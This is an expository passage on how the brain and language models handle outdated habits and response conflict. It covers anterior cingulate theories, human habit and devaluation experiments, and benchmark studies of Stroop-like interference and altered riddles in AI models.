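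When no second arrow appeared and people responded correctly, there should have been little conflict whatever the colour. Yet the ACC was more active for the colour that had often led to errors. However, people might have prepared both responses when they saw that colour, which would have created conflict even on these trials. Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also failed to find the effect in three experiments published in 2007, although they did find the usual activity for errors.

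### Surprise, good or bad

In 2011 William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a broader theory, the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model. In this model, the ACC learns which outcomes tend to follow each response in a given situation and becomes active when the actual outcome differs from the prediction. An unexpected success therefore activates it as much as an unexpected failure. Errors usually activate the ACC because they are rare and therefore unexpected.

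Some single-cell recordings support this. Shenhav and colleagues review studies in which cells in the ACC responded similarly to outcomes that were better and worse than expected. In an experiment with rats, each trial began when the animal put its nose into a port to receive an odour that signalled where to find a reward. Rats went to the port faster after a surprising reward, whether it had been larger or smaller than usual, and activity in the ACC predicted how much their speed changed. Surprise may make an animal attend more closely on the next trial, as conflict is thought to do in people.

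In *Testing competing models of dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, Vassena, Deraeve and Alexander (2018) compared surprise with competing quantities in a single experiment, which they published in a journal in 2020. Twenty-two people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of abstract pictures. They had already learned that each picture was worth between 10 and 80 cents, and they received the value of one picture from the pair they chose.

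If the ACC tracks conflict or difficulty, it should be most active when the two pairs are worth about the same, and its activity should fall steadily as one pair becomes better. The PRO model also predicts high activity for close choices, but it predicts another rise for very easy ones. Alexander and Vassena explain in *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control* that very unequal pairs were rare in the experiment, and therefore surprising. As the PRO model predicted, ACC activity was high for close choices, lower for moderately unequal ones, and high again when one pair was far better, so a graph of activity against the difference in value looked like a W.

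The rise at the two ends is good evidence that conflict between the options was not the only influence on the ACC, but weaker evidence that surprise caused the rise. Vriens and colleagues reproduced the W with a different model. It adds a signal for the expected value of the choice, which is highest when the options are very unequal, to a signal for control, which is highest when they are close.

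Vriens and colleagues also point to results that surprise can't explain. In one brain-imaging experiment, people saw one, four, six or eight words and, after a delay, had to say whether a test word had been among them. The experimenters had balanced the task so that longer lists were no more surprising than shorter ones, and people were about equally accurate on all of them. Yet the ACC became steadily more active as the number of words increased, as expected if its activity reflects effort or control.

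### Time on task

The simplest alternative is that the ACC is active for as long as a person works on a response. Jack Grinband and colleagues argued in 2011 that this could explain the main finding from the Stroop task, because people take longer on incongruent trials. When they compared slow congruent trials with fast incongruent ones, activity in the region depended on how long people had taken, not on whether the word matched the ink.

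Nick Yeung, Jonathan Cohen and Matthew Botvinick replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* that this argument assumes more conflict on every incongruent trial than on any congruent one, which the conflict theory does not imply. A congruent trial may be slow because the person's attention wandered and another response became active, while an incongruent trial may be fast because the person was concentrating on the ink. They argued that the results were what their theory had predicted. Grinband, Savitskaya and colleagues answered in turn, as the title of their *Conflict, error likelihood, and RT* (2011) indicates. Neither side could settle the matter with the Stroop task alone, because conflict and response time will rise together if competition between responses makes people slow.

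Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Is More Consistent*, therefore added a task with only one possible response. Twenty-four adults did this task and one with distractors. In the single-response task, no other key competed with the correct one, but people still responded faster on some trials than on others. In both tasks, activity in the region that includes the ACC increased with response time. The increase in the single-response task was large enough to account for the difference in activity between congruent and incongruent trials in the distractor task. A defender of the conflict theory could say that pressing the key still competed with waiting, but then almost any delay would count as conflict.

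Other results support the conflict account, at least in some brain regions. In *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict are not Sensitive to Time*, people responded with eye movements, and conflict-related activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, just above the ACC, did not depend on response time. The investigators concluded that Grinband's claim might hold for the ACC but not for the whole surrounding region. Shenhav and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys chose between a small reward and a larger one that came with a puff of air to the eye. The firing of some cells towards the front of the ACC depended on how closely matched the two options were, even after the investigators allowed for response time. Shenhav and colleagues add that the time account can't explain why the ACC responds to rewards and losses.

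The problem affects much of the older evidence. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (2024) points out that simply comparing high-conflict with low-conflict trials cannot separate the effect of conflict from that of response time, because response times also differ between the trials. A very simple mechanism could measure elapsed time, but its disadvantage as a signal for overriding habits is that habitual responses are usually fast.

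### The expected value of control

None of these signals answers a further question, which is whether overriding the habit is worth the trouble. People find it effortful to exert control, and will delay a goal or give up some reward to avoid it. Shenhav and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the dorsal ACC therefore estimates the expected value of control (EVC), meaning the benefit of applying a given amount of control to a given task, minus the cost:

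EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The "signal" is a candidate setting of control that specifies a task, such as naming the ink color, and an intensity. The "state" is the current situation, including how difficult the task is and how motivated the person is. The brain multiplies the probability of each possible outcome under that setting by the outcome's value, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost, which rises with intensity. It then adopts the setting with the highest total.

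Suppose a person doing the Stroop task answers correctly with a probability of 0.6 without special effort and 0.9 when concentrating. A wrong answer is worth nothing, and the effort of concentrating subtracts 2 from the expected value. If a correct answer is worth 10, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 without concentrating and 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 with it, so concentrating is worthwhile. If a correct answer is worth 5, the expected values are 3 and 2.5, so concentrating is not worthwhile. The two options are equal when a correct answer is worth about 6.7, because the extra 0.3 in accuracy is then worth 2.

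The word and the ink are the same in both cases, and so is the conflict between them before the person decides how hard to concentrate. A system that responded only to conflict would therefore respond the same way in both.

The theory also allows for intermediate amounts of control. In this table, moderate effort raises accuracy to 0.75 at a cost of 0.6.

| Control | Probability of a correct answer | Cost | EVC if a correct answer is worth 10 | EVC if it is worth 5 |
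|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 3.15 |
| Full | 0.9 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |

When less is at stake, a little control is best. Penalties matter as much as rewards. If a correct answer earns 5 but a wrong one loses 5, full control is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 2, while no control is worth 1.

An outcome can also be valuable because of what it leads to:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)

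The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0.5, and a correct answer earns 5 now and leads to a situation worth 10, the answer's value is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, which makes full control the best choice again.

Conflict still matters in this theory because strong conflict suggests that the person will often be wrong without more control. If there were little conflict and the person were already right 85% of the time, concentrating would add only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than its cost. Shenhav and colleagues list slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain as other evidence that a task needs more control. They also list signs that a person should be doing a different task, such as an instruction, a falling payoff or the recollection of something else that needs doing. The driver who meant to buy fish needs such a recollection, but the theory does not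 explain what brings it about.

### Evidence that value matters

According to the theory, the dorsal ACC should be more active both when a task is harder and when more depends on it. In 2009, Kouneiher and colleagues found both effects in a letter-classification task. Activity rose with the difficulty of the trial and with the average size of the bonuses in that block, even on trials that carried no bonus.

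Incentives also affect which kind of control people use. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) describes recent work in which people responded faster when good performance earned a reward, and more slowly and accurately when poor performance brought a penalty. A single calculation of benefits and drawbacks can produce both adjustments, but a measure of conflict can do so only if something else determines whether the person should be quick or careful.

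*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* applies the theory to habits, treating a habit as the default that runs unless control would achieve a better outcome. The relevant experiments use cues that prompt an action by bringing its reward to mind. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes one in which people learned to associate symbols and actions with different currencies, and seeing a symbol made them perform the matching action more often. When the experimenters announced that a financial crash had made one currency worthless, its symbol no longer had this effect. In another experiment, the experimenters made the reward, lemonade, taste bad. The cue lost its influence only when people had to drink the lemonade soon afterwards.

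These results would be expected if people override a cue only when enough is at stake. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that the cue prompts the action only because the person wants the reward. If so, there may have been no habit to override.

### Can the theory be tested?

The EVC theory assigns so many functions to one region, the dorsal ACC, that it can accommodate very different results. For example, when people could choose whether to do a demanding visual search, the dorsal ACC was most active on the trials they decided to skip. Shenhav and colleagues interpret this as a response to the cost of control, but one could equally have expected the most activity when people chose to exert control. They also count both the imaging results and Sheth and colleagues' contrary single-cell recordings as consistent with the theory, attributing the imaging results to monitoring and the recordings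 to specification.

Vassena and colleagues complained that researchers were inventing new theories faster than they tested them, and their experiment with pairs of pictures also tested EVC. Alexander and Vassena report that they found no brain region whose activity matched the optimal control signal. However, they had to build their own version of the theory to get predictions for their task. In this version, people use control on difficult choices to lower their decision threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they respond, so that they don't miss the deadline. Their analysis of response times seemed to confirm that people did this.

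In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalysed the same responses and disagreed with the original analysis. That analysis assumed that people gave equal weight to both pictures in a pair, but they gave about five times as much weight to the more valuable one. It also assumed that the threshold stays fixed during a trial, whereas people under time pressure tend to settle for less evidence as the deadline approaches. When Ritz and colleagues accounted for both effects, thresholds were, if anything, higher on difficult choices.

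Ritz and colleagues then simulated the task with a model that never adjusts its threshold to the values of the options. The model matched people's responses well. When they applied a slightly improved version of the original analysis to the simulated responses, the analysis still found lower thresholds on difficult choices, although the simulation included no such adjustment.

If people were not using this kind of control, the failure to find a matching signal in the brain is not evidence against EVC. But the reanalysis is not evidence for EVC either. It covers one small experiment, and Ritz and colleagues did not reanalyse the brain data, so the W-shaped pattern still needs an explanation. They argue that any theory in which the ACC monitors both conflict and surprise can explain the pattern, including EVC. That may be true, but it also illustrates the critics' complaint. Both sides have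 an interest in the result, since Alexander helped create the PRO model and Shenhav the EVC theory. A test would be fairer if both sides agreed on the predictions before collecting the data.

### Deciding whether to decide

To work out whether control is worthwhile, the brain has to compare several settings, which presumably takes effort too. Shenhav and colleagues leave open how the brain could make this estimate and how much effort the estimate might take.

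Suppose making the estimate reduces the payoff by 0.5. The estimate is worth making when a correct answer is worth 10, because the best control setting then gains 1 over no control. If a correct answer is worth only 5, the best setting gains 0.15, and the person would have done better not to consider the question. To know which case they were in, they would need a rough estimate of the value of making an estimate, which leads to the same regress as the supervisor did.

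Ritz and colleagues raise a related objection to the version of EVC that Vassena's group tested. In that version, control depends on the values of the two options, which the person is still trying to work out. Someone who already knew those values would not need control. The Stroop example avoids this problem because the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 describe how well the person does on trials of this kind. The person can learn them without knowing whether the answer to the current trial is "red" or "green".

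Learning may also stop the regress. Vriens and colleagues' 2025 model learns from experience how much control to apply in each kind of situation. It tries different amounts, receives the reward minus a penalty for the control it used, and updates its estimates according to how far the result differed from them. When a familiar situation returns, it selects the amount that has worked best, so it doesn't first have to calculate whether a calculation would be worthwhile. With settings from earlier studies, the model reproduced the main patterns of ACC activity in the picture task, the word-memory task and a third task about when to give up one source of reward and look for another.

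Vriens and colleagues compared their simulations with already known results, so the model has yet to predict new ones. In the model, the decision to use control also resembles a habit, because a familiar situation prompts whatever amount of control has proved worthwhile there before. On the driver's usual road home, that amount is probably very small.

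## When does an outdated habit produce no conflict signal?

If a habit has no competitor, a conflict monitor has nothing to measure, however wrong the habit has become.

### A habit without a rival

Suppose the habit "drive home" and the intention "turn for the fish store" inhibit each other with a strength of 1, and the habit has an activation of 0.8 as the driver nears the junction. If we count the pair once, conflict is the product of the two activations. The habit stays at 0.8, so conflict depends only on how active the intention is.

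| "Drive home" | "Turn for the fish store" | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row the habit is stronger, but a little more attention or some favorable random noise could still get him to the store. In the bottom row nothing competes with the habit, so he is certain to go home and there is no conflict signal.

A more sensitive monitor would not solve this. On an evening when the driver only wants to get home, seeing the turn might faintly remind him of the fish store and activate the turn to 0.1. Conflict would then be 0.08, the same as on the evening when he needed fish and had nearly forgotten. A monitor that responded to 0.08 would respond on both evenings, and the false alarms would soon give him good reason to ignore it.

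Conflict would not appear just after the mistake either. It does in the flanker task because the letters keep activating the right response, but the road beyond the junction looks the way it does every evening and mostly activates more driving home. Botvinick's group also allowed for conflict between representations other than responses, such as two competing tasks, but conflict still depends on multiplying the activations of two units, so a plan to buy fish that has zero activation can't conflict with anything.

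### Three ways to lose the rival

The driver has no competing response to create a conflict signal because his intention to go to the store has faded. He knows the way and would turn off if he thought of it. An attentional checkpoint just before the junction would let him notice the problem in time to turn.

He could prepare a checkpoint by tying his plan to something he will see on the way, such as "if I pass the petrol station, I will move into the turning lane". Psychologists call such if-then plans implementation intentions. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues in which plans of the form "if I see this picture, I will press that key" reduced slips more than plans that named only the outcome to avoid. This may be because seeing the cue reminds people of the plan, whereas they have to remember the outcome unaided.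 Webb and colleagues used if-then plans to break an association that people had practised for five days in the laboratory, but the plans did not break their participants' smoking habits.

A colleague of the professor who has not heard about the renovation never formed an intention to use another entrance, so she has none that could fade. A checkpoint would not help her, because if she stopped halfway and asked herself where she was going, she would correctly answer "to my office" and carry on towards the closed door. Unless somebody tells her or she sees a notice, she can discover the problem only from an unexpected outcome, after she has acted on the habit. Her mistake leads only to a short extra walk, but waiting for the outcome is a poor method where a first mistake is dangerous.

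People can also know the right response to every situation but be wrong about which situation they are in. The bus driver who hit the railway bridge in Wales presumably knew that a double-decker would not fit under it, but while he was not thinking of his bus as a double-decker, nothing competed with his usual route. His knowledge of the bus may instead have faded, and the two explanations are hard to separate after the event. Asking himself where he was going would not have been enough, because his mistake was about the vehicle. He needed to recognise something new, such as the sound of passengers going upstairs. People can recognise novelty before they act, but only if they notice the unfamiliar feature and connect it with what they are about to do.

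### Noticing that the rules have changed

The colleague at the closed door has to decide whether it is stuck this morning or out of use for months. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, proposed that the brain handles this problem with two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a familiar situation. Unexpected uncertainty arises when events violate predictions so strongly that the situation itself may have changed. Someone who watches the weather forecast every day knows that it is sometimes wrong, and allows for that when deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the forecasts suddenly become much less accurate, that person should start to rely on something else.

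Yu and Dayan worked out the idea for a task in which several coloured arrows appear, followed by a light on the left or right. One colour predicts the side of the light with some reliability, and the other arrows are irrelevant. From time to time, the relevant colour and its reliability change without warning. The ideal solution would keep track of every possible colour and reliability at once, which Yu and Dayan considered too demanding for a brain. Their simpler method assumes that one colour is relevant and keeps two running estimates. They suggest that the chemical acetylcholine (ACh) signals how often that arrow is wrong, and that norepinephrine (NE) signals how doubtful it is that this colour is still the relevant one. After a wrong prediction, the method concludes that the rule has changed if

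NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

The formula compares two explanations of the error. If the rule is the same, the arrow is wrong with probability ACh. If another colour has taken over, the old arrow is irrelevant and is wrong half the time. The formula multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely its explanation already seemed. A change is therefore the better explanation when 0.5 × NE is greater than ACh × (1 − NE), which rearranges to the formula above.

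If an arrow is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02, so a single error is decisive even after only slight suspicion. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and one more error means little. A failure is thus most informative when the habit has been very reliable, even though such a habit may give a conflict monitor almost nothing to measure. The colleague should give up on a door that has opened every morning for years the first time it fails to open, but she should push harder if it sticks on three mornings in ten.

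In a simulation of 600 trials, the relevant arrow was wrong 1%, then 30%, then 15% of the time. The method tracked the changes well, with an occasional false alarm. When Yu and Dayan halved the NE signal, it detected the first change late and missed the second, much as people with frontal damage keep using an old card-sorting rule. Halving the ACh signal instead made the method treat ordinary errors as rule changes. Halving both did less harm than halving either one alone, because the two faults partly cancelled out.

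Some biological evidence supports the role of NE. In an experiment that Yu and Dayan cite, rats learned to find their way through a maze by its layout and then had to use visual cues instead. Rats given a drug that raises NE made the change faster. According to the theory, they were quicker to abandon a rule rather than better learners in general, which would be a disadvantage when the rule had stayed the same. Yu and Dayan concede that the line between their two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, since a person who has seen the rules change many times will come to expect it. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* (2005), they extended the theory from slow changes in NE to brief bursts.

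In *How uncertain are you?*, Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány (2023) tested how the two kinds of uncertainty interact in people. Participants guessed which hand a cartoon figure had hidden a stone in. The figure favoured one hand and sometimes switched its preference to the other. In the second experiment, with 37 participants, the stone was in the favoured hand 85% of the time in one block and 65% in the other. Across the study, noisier conditions made switches harder for people to detect, as shown by both their choices and their pupil responses (pupils widen with arousal). Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because even a perfect observer needs more evidence when the evidence is less reliable.

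Pajkossy and colleagues also point out that knowing the rule has changed is different from being unsure what to do. When there are only two hands to choose between, someone who is 95% sure that the figure has switched knows which to choose, and uncertainty is greatest when a switch seems about 50% likely. Outside the laboratory there are usually more options, so the colleague may be certain that her door is closed but not know which of the others is open.

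None of this would help the driver, because only his goal for the evening has changed. The road home still leads home, so a system that had learned where the road goes would have predicted everything that happened.

### Four thousand trials with the old rule

Experimenters can make a habit outdated by training a response and then changing which response is correct. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. The participants practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols, and the participants learned the new arrangement at their own pace until they had responded correctly to every symbol five times in a row.

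This took them 44 trials on average. When the same people had barely practised the original arrangement, it took 40, which was not significantly different. This measure therefore gave no evidence that four days of practice had created a habit.

The next test limited how long participants had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, with the symbol appearing 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, they were guessing. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during training. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, these habitual errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. The difference was 7 points in the next 300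 milliseconds.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a symbol prepares a response without necessarily triggering it. The old response is ready first, and the new one later replaces it. The habit is present on every trial, but it shows only if the person responds between those two times. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds and the new one after 500. A person who has to respond at 300 milliseconds guesses. At 450 they press the old key, and at 600 they press the new one.

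These participants knew the new rule and were trying to follow it, but their habit may briefly have had no effective competing response. If conflict rises only as the new response builds up, the conflict signal comes too late for someone who must act at 450 milliseconds. This is an inference, because the experiment recorded key presses, not brain activity, and the new response may have been partly active before it was ready.

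In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Under time pressure, they made even more habitual errors than the four-day group, by 10 percentage points in the early window. They did not need significantly longer than that group to prepare the new response, so there was no clear sign that their habit had become stronger or harder to override. In the model, the extra errors occur because practice made the old response ready sooner, which left more time for it to be produced before the new one was ready.

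Several groups have since replicated the basic finding, including Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*. Twenty-eight people trained online for six days, 1,440 trials in all, in a game where they contacted four organisations by phone or by bicycle. Two of the organisations then changed their preference. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, participants were right on 89% of the unchanged trials and 64% of the changed ones. Old responses to the changed organisations were about 28 percentage points less common when people had more than 1,100 milliseconds. The study is better evidence for the effect of time than for the effect of practice, because it had no group with little training. It also offered only two responses, so any wrong guess on a changed trial counted as a habitual error.

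### Five failures to create a habit

A habit can also become outdated because its result is no longer worth having. In outcome devaluation experiments, researchers train subjects to perform an action for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the subjects continue. The test gives no feedback, so subjects can't learn from it that the action has become pointless. After long training, Dickinson's rats kept performing the action even though the reward had been devalued. For years, the only experiment to find the same effect in people was a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants.

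de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce such habits, including two close repetitions of the 2009 experiment.

| What people did | How the outcome lost its value | People | Practice compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock | The experimenter disconnected one of two shock devices | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
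| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | The experimenter removed one of two earpieces | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per picture |
| Pressed keys to win coins | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Pressed keys to win M&Ms or Fritos | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressed keys to win M&Ms or popcorn | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

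More practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments. The statistical evidence against an effect of practice was moderate in the three experiments with rewards and inconclusive in the two with pedals. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by an average of 74% on the side where the shock was gone and by 2% on the other side. The popcorn experiment ended with a speeded test that showed each picture for 800 milliseconds. People pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other snack.

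The coin experiment used the slips-of-action task, in which people see pictures in rapid succession and must respond only to those that lead to something still worth having. The time pressure should favour habits, but people made no more slips after 160 repetitions than after 32.

De Wit and colleagues offer several explanations. Their training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people take 66 days on average to form a habit (range 18 to 254). Their participants heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, while those in the 2009 study heard it only on the first day. The earlier participants also lay in a noisy scanner, which may have stressed them enough to weaken deliberate control. Or the tests may mostly measure how well people pursue their goals rather than how strong their habits are.

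The last explanation fits the argument about missing rival responses. A person who has just watched an experimenter unplug the shock device has the right alternative firmly in mind. Habits may well have formed in these experiments but lost out to that alternative every time. We can infer little from the results about how the same habits would affect behavior a week later, with nobody there to mention the device.

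Adding time pressure has not made the devaluation test detect habits either. Rafei and colleagues gave another 29 people the same six days of training, then told them that one of the rewards in the game had become boring and that they should stop responding for it. Even with less than half a second to prepare, people held back on about 83% of those trials. Extra time improved the average score by only 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale of how poorly people adapted, compared with 0.41 in the group whose responses had been swapped. Holding back is probably an easy default when time is short, whereas people have to find the new response when responses are swapped.

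Some apparent habits in these tests may not be habits. Over the six days, participants' knowledge of which organisation led to which reward fell from 93% to 79%, and people who knew less tended to distinguish less between rewards that still mattered and those that didn't. Someone who has forgotten what an action leads to can't tell that it has become pointless, and will continue without conflict even if the habit is weak. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) raises a related problem, that goal-directed actions can look like habits when the experimenter has failed to make the outcome worthless.

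Researchers have made progress since 2018. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that longer training on a phone app used in daily life did make people less sensitive to devaluation. Unexpectedly, those who engaged with the app most were more likely to stay flexible, despite practising more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the experimenters had to exclude roughly half the participants from one version and 30% from another, and they have yet to compare the task with other measures of habit.

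### How far Stroop conflict resembles an outdated habit

When people know that a trained response has become wrong, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) does respond. Botvinick and colleagues cite a 1993 brain-imaging study by Paus and others, in which people practised a set of responses extensively and then had to use a different arrangement. The ACC was more active under the new arrangement, whether people responded with eye movements, key presses or spoken words.

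Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, found a similar result in 23 people doing the slips-of-action task. Participants learned which key to press for each of six pictures of fruit to win another fruit. Two of the six rewards then lost their value in each block. The ACC was more active when a picture led to a worthless fruit than when people responded for a valuable one. However, people usually withheld the key press for worthless fruit, slipping on a median of 5 trials in 72, so the comparison is also between withholding a key press and making one. In the 16 people who made at least four slips, slips were accompanied by more activity in the paracingulate gyrus, which borders the ACC.

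These slips therefore probably produced a conflict signal, and the procedure suggests why. Participants could start each block only after seeing which two fruits had lost their value and picking them out correctly, whereas the driver gets no such reminder at the junction.

The Stroop task resembles an outdated habit even less. Reading is not outdated, and people return to it as soon as they leave the laboratory. They have also named colours since childhood, and the ink colour that determines the right answer is in front of them. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, people had only a few dozen trials to learn to press a new key for the same symbol that had prompted the old one, and at the junction almost nothing in view prompts the turn.

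Because of this difference, low conflict can mean either that someone naming ink colours is concentrating well or that a driver has forgotten where he is going. In the Stroop simulation, weaker attention to the ink raised conflict, because the ink kept activating its own answer while the word met less resistance. But a weaker intention to buy fish lowers conflict, because the intention was nearly all that kept the turn active.

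## Do AI models show capture errors and conflict signals?

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next one. Researchers can therefore measure how likely a rival answer was even when the model did not give it. They have no comparably direct measure of how active "turn for the fish store" was in the driver's mind as he passed the junction. Training also gives these models something like habits, because a sequence that appears often in the training text becomes a likely continuation.

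### Stroop tasks without ink

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 language models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and compared the results with published data from people. On the Stroop task, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

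These averages mostly describe small models. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters exceeded people's rate of word-reading errors by an average of 8.9 percentage points rather than 33.4, and only four of the nine made more of these errors than people did. All 54 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results don't show how the strongest closed models behave.

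It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from habit. In the text version, a written label replaces the ink, so the model gets two colour words and has to repeat one of them, rather than choosing between reading a word and naming a colour. Some models may have failed to work out which word the instructions meant. This failure wouldn't show up in congruent trials, because both words are the same.

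Instructions also matter when the colours appear in an image. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used pictures of coloured words and the ambiguous question "What color is the word in this image?" Most models did much worse on incongruent pictures, but for one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the size of the drop depended strongly on the question's wording.

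*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) also found lower accuracy on incongruent items. However, 37 of 43 models did about equally well at naming the colour and reading the word. Most of these models therefore show interference, but not the imbalance between the two tasks that led psychologists to treat reading as a habit in people.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), language models were nearly perfect on congruent flanker rows but only 40% to 60% accurate on incongruent ones. On Hou's flanker task, conflict lowered the models' scores by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. When the task was to respond to one colour and hold back for another, none of Hou's nine largest models ever responded when it should have held back, while people did so on 21.4% of those trials. But the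 text version has no time pressure, which accounts for much of the difficulty people have in holding back. Hou and colleagues conclude that a model can show the same effects as people without behaving as people do, let alone using the same mechanism.

### When "doctor" means "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a Stroop-like task on something language models certainly have, the usual associations of words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", using only that definition. The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a bland word such as "class". For each prompt, Wang calculates how far the right answer is ahead:

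*S* = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

The interference is the lead that the familiar word costs:

Δ = *S*(control) − *S*(conflict)

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, *S* averaged 16.64 over six control words and was 8.03 for "doctor", so Δ was 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so "forest" was about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" in the control prompts and about 3,000 times as likely after "doctor". Counting only "hospital" answers would almost certainly have revealed no interference.

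Across 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the average Δ ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar word typically cut the right answer's advantage by a factor of about 4 to 15. The interference was greater when the model normally preferred the familiar answer more strongly, as one would expect of a habit. This pattern did not hold when Wang redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" as "big", although Wang considers those cases the closest to the Stroop task.

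Wang also tried to restore the right answer's lead over the familiar one in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, by copying internal activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt. Copying them at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention of the word) restored nearly all of the lost lead. When Wang took the activations for the new meaning from a different item, the familiar answer still lost support, but the right answer lost more.

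In Norman and Shallice's model, too, inhibiting "drive home" does not get the driver to the fish store if the schema for turning off the usual route is too weak. The repair experiment did not show a similar supervisor in the AI model, because Wang supplied the helpful activations from outside. It also covered only words redefined as their opposites.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Altered puzzles produce outright errors that look more like capture errors. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Sunday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people. They also tested how many of the original riddles each model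 could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
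| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the question as if it still had a trick. Some of these may be closer to Norman's mode errors than to capture errors, because a model can treat a plain question as a riddle without retrieving any particular riddle.

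Memory for the particular riddle also mattered. The better a model could recall the original, the more likely it was to solve that version and the less likely it was to answer the altered one correctly. Similarly, more practice at making coffee led Botvinick and Plaut's network to add cream to tea more often.

Recall can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of originals but differed by more than 50 points on the altered ones. The experiment does not show what allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro to override the familiar answer. All nine models answered without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, so the scores may understate what some of them can do.

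People may have done better than the models on the altered riddles because their habit was weaker, rather than because their control was better. Participants solved only half of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded the few trials on which someone already knew the riddle, so most participants had no practised answer to override.

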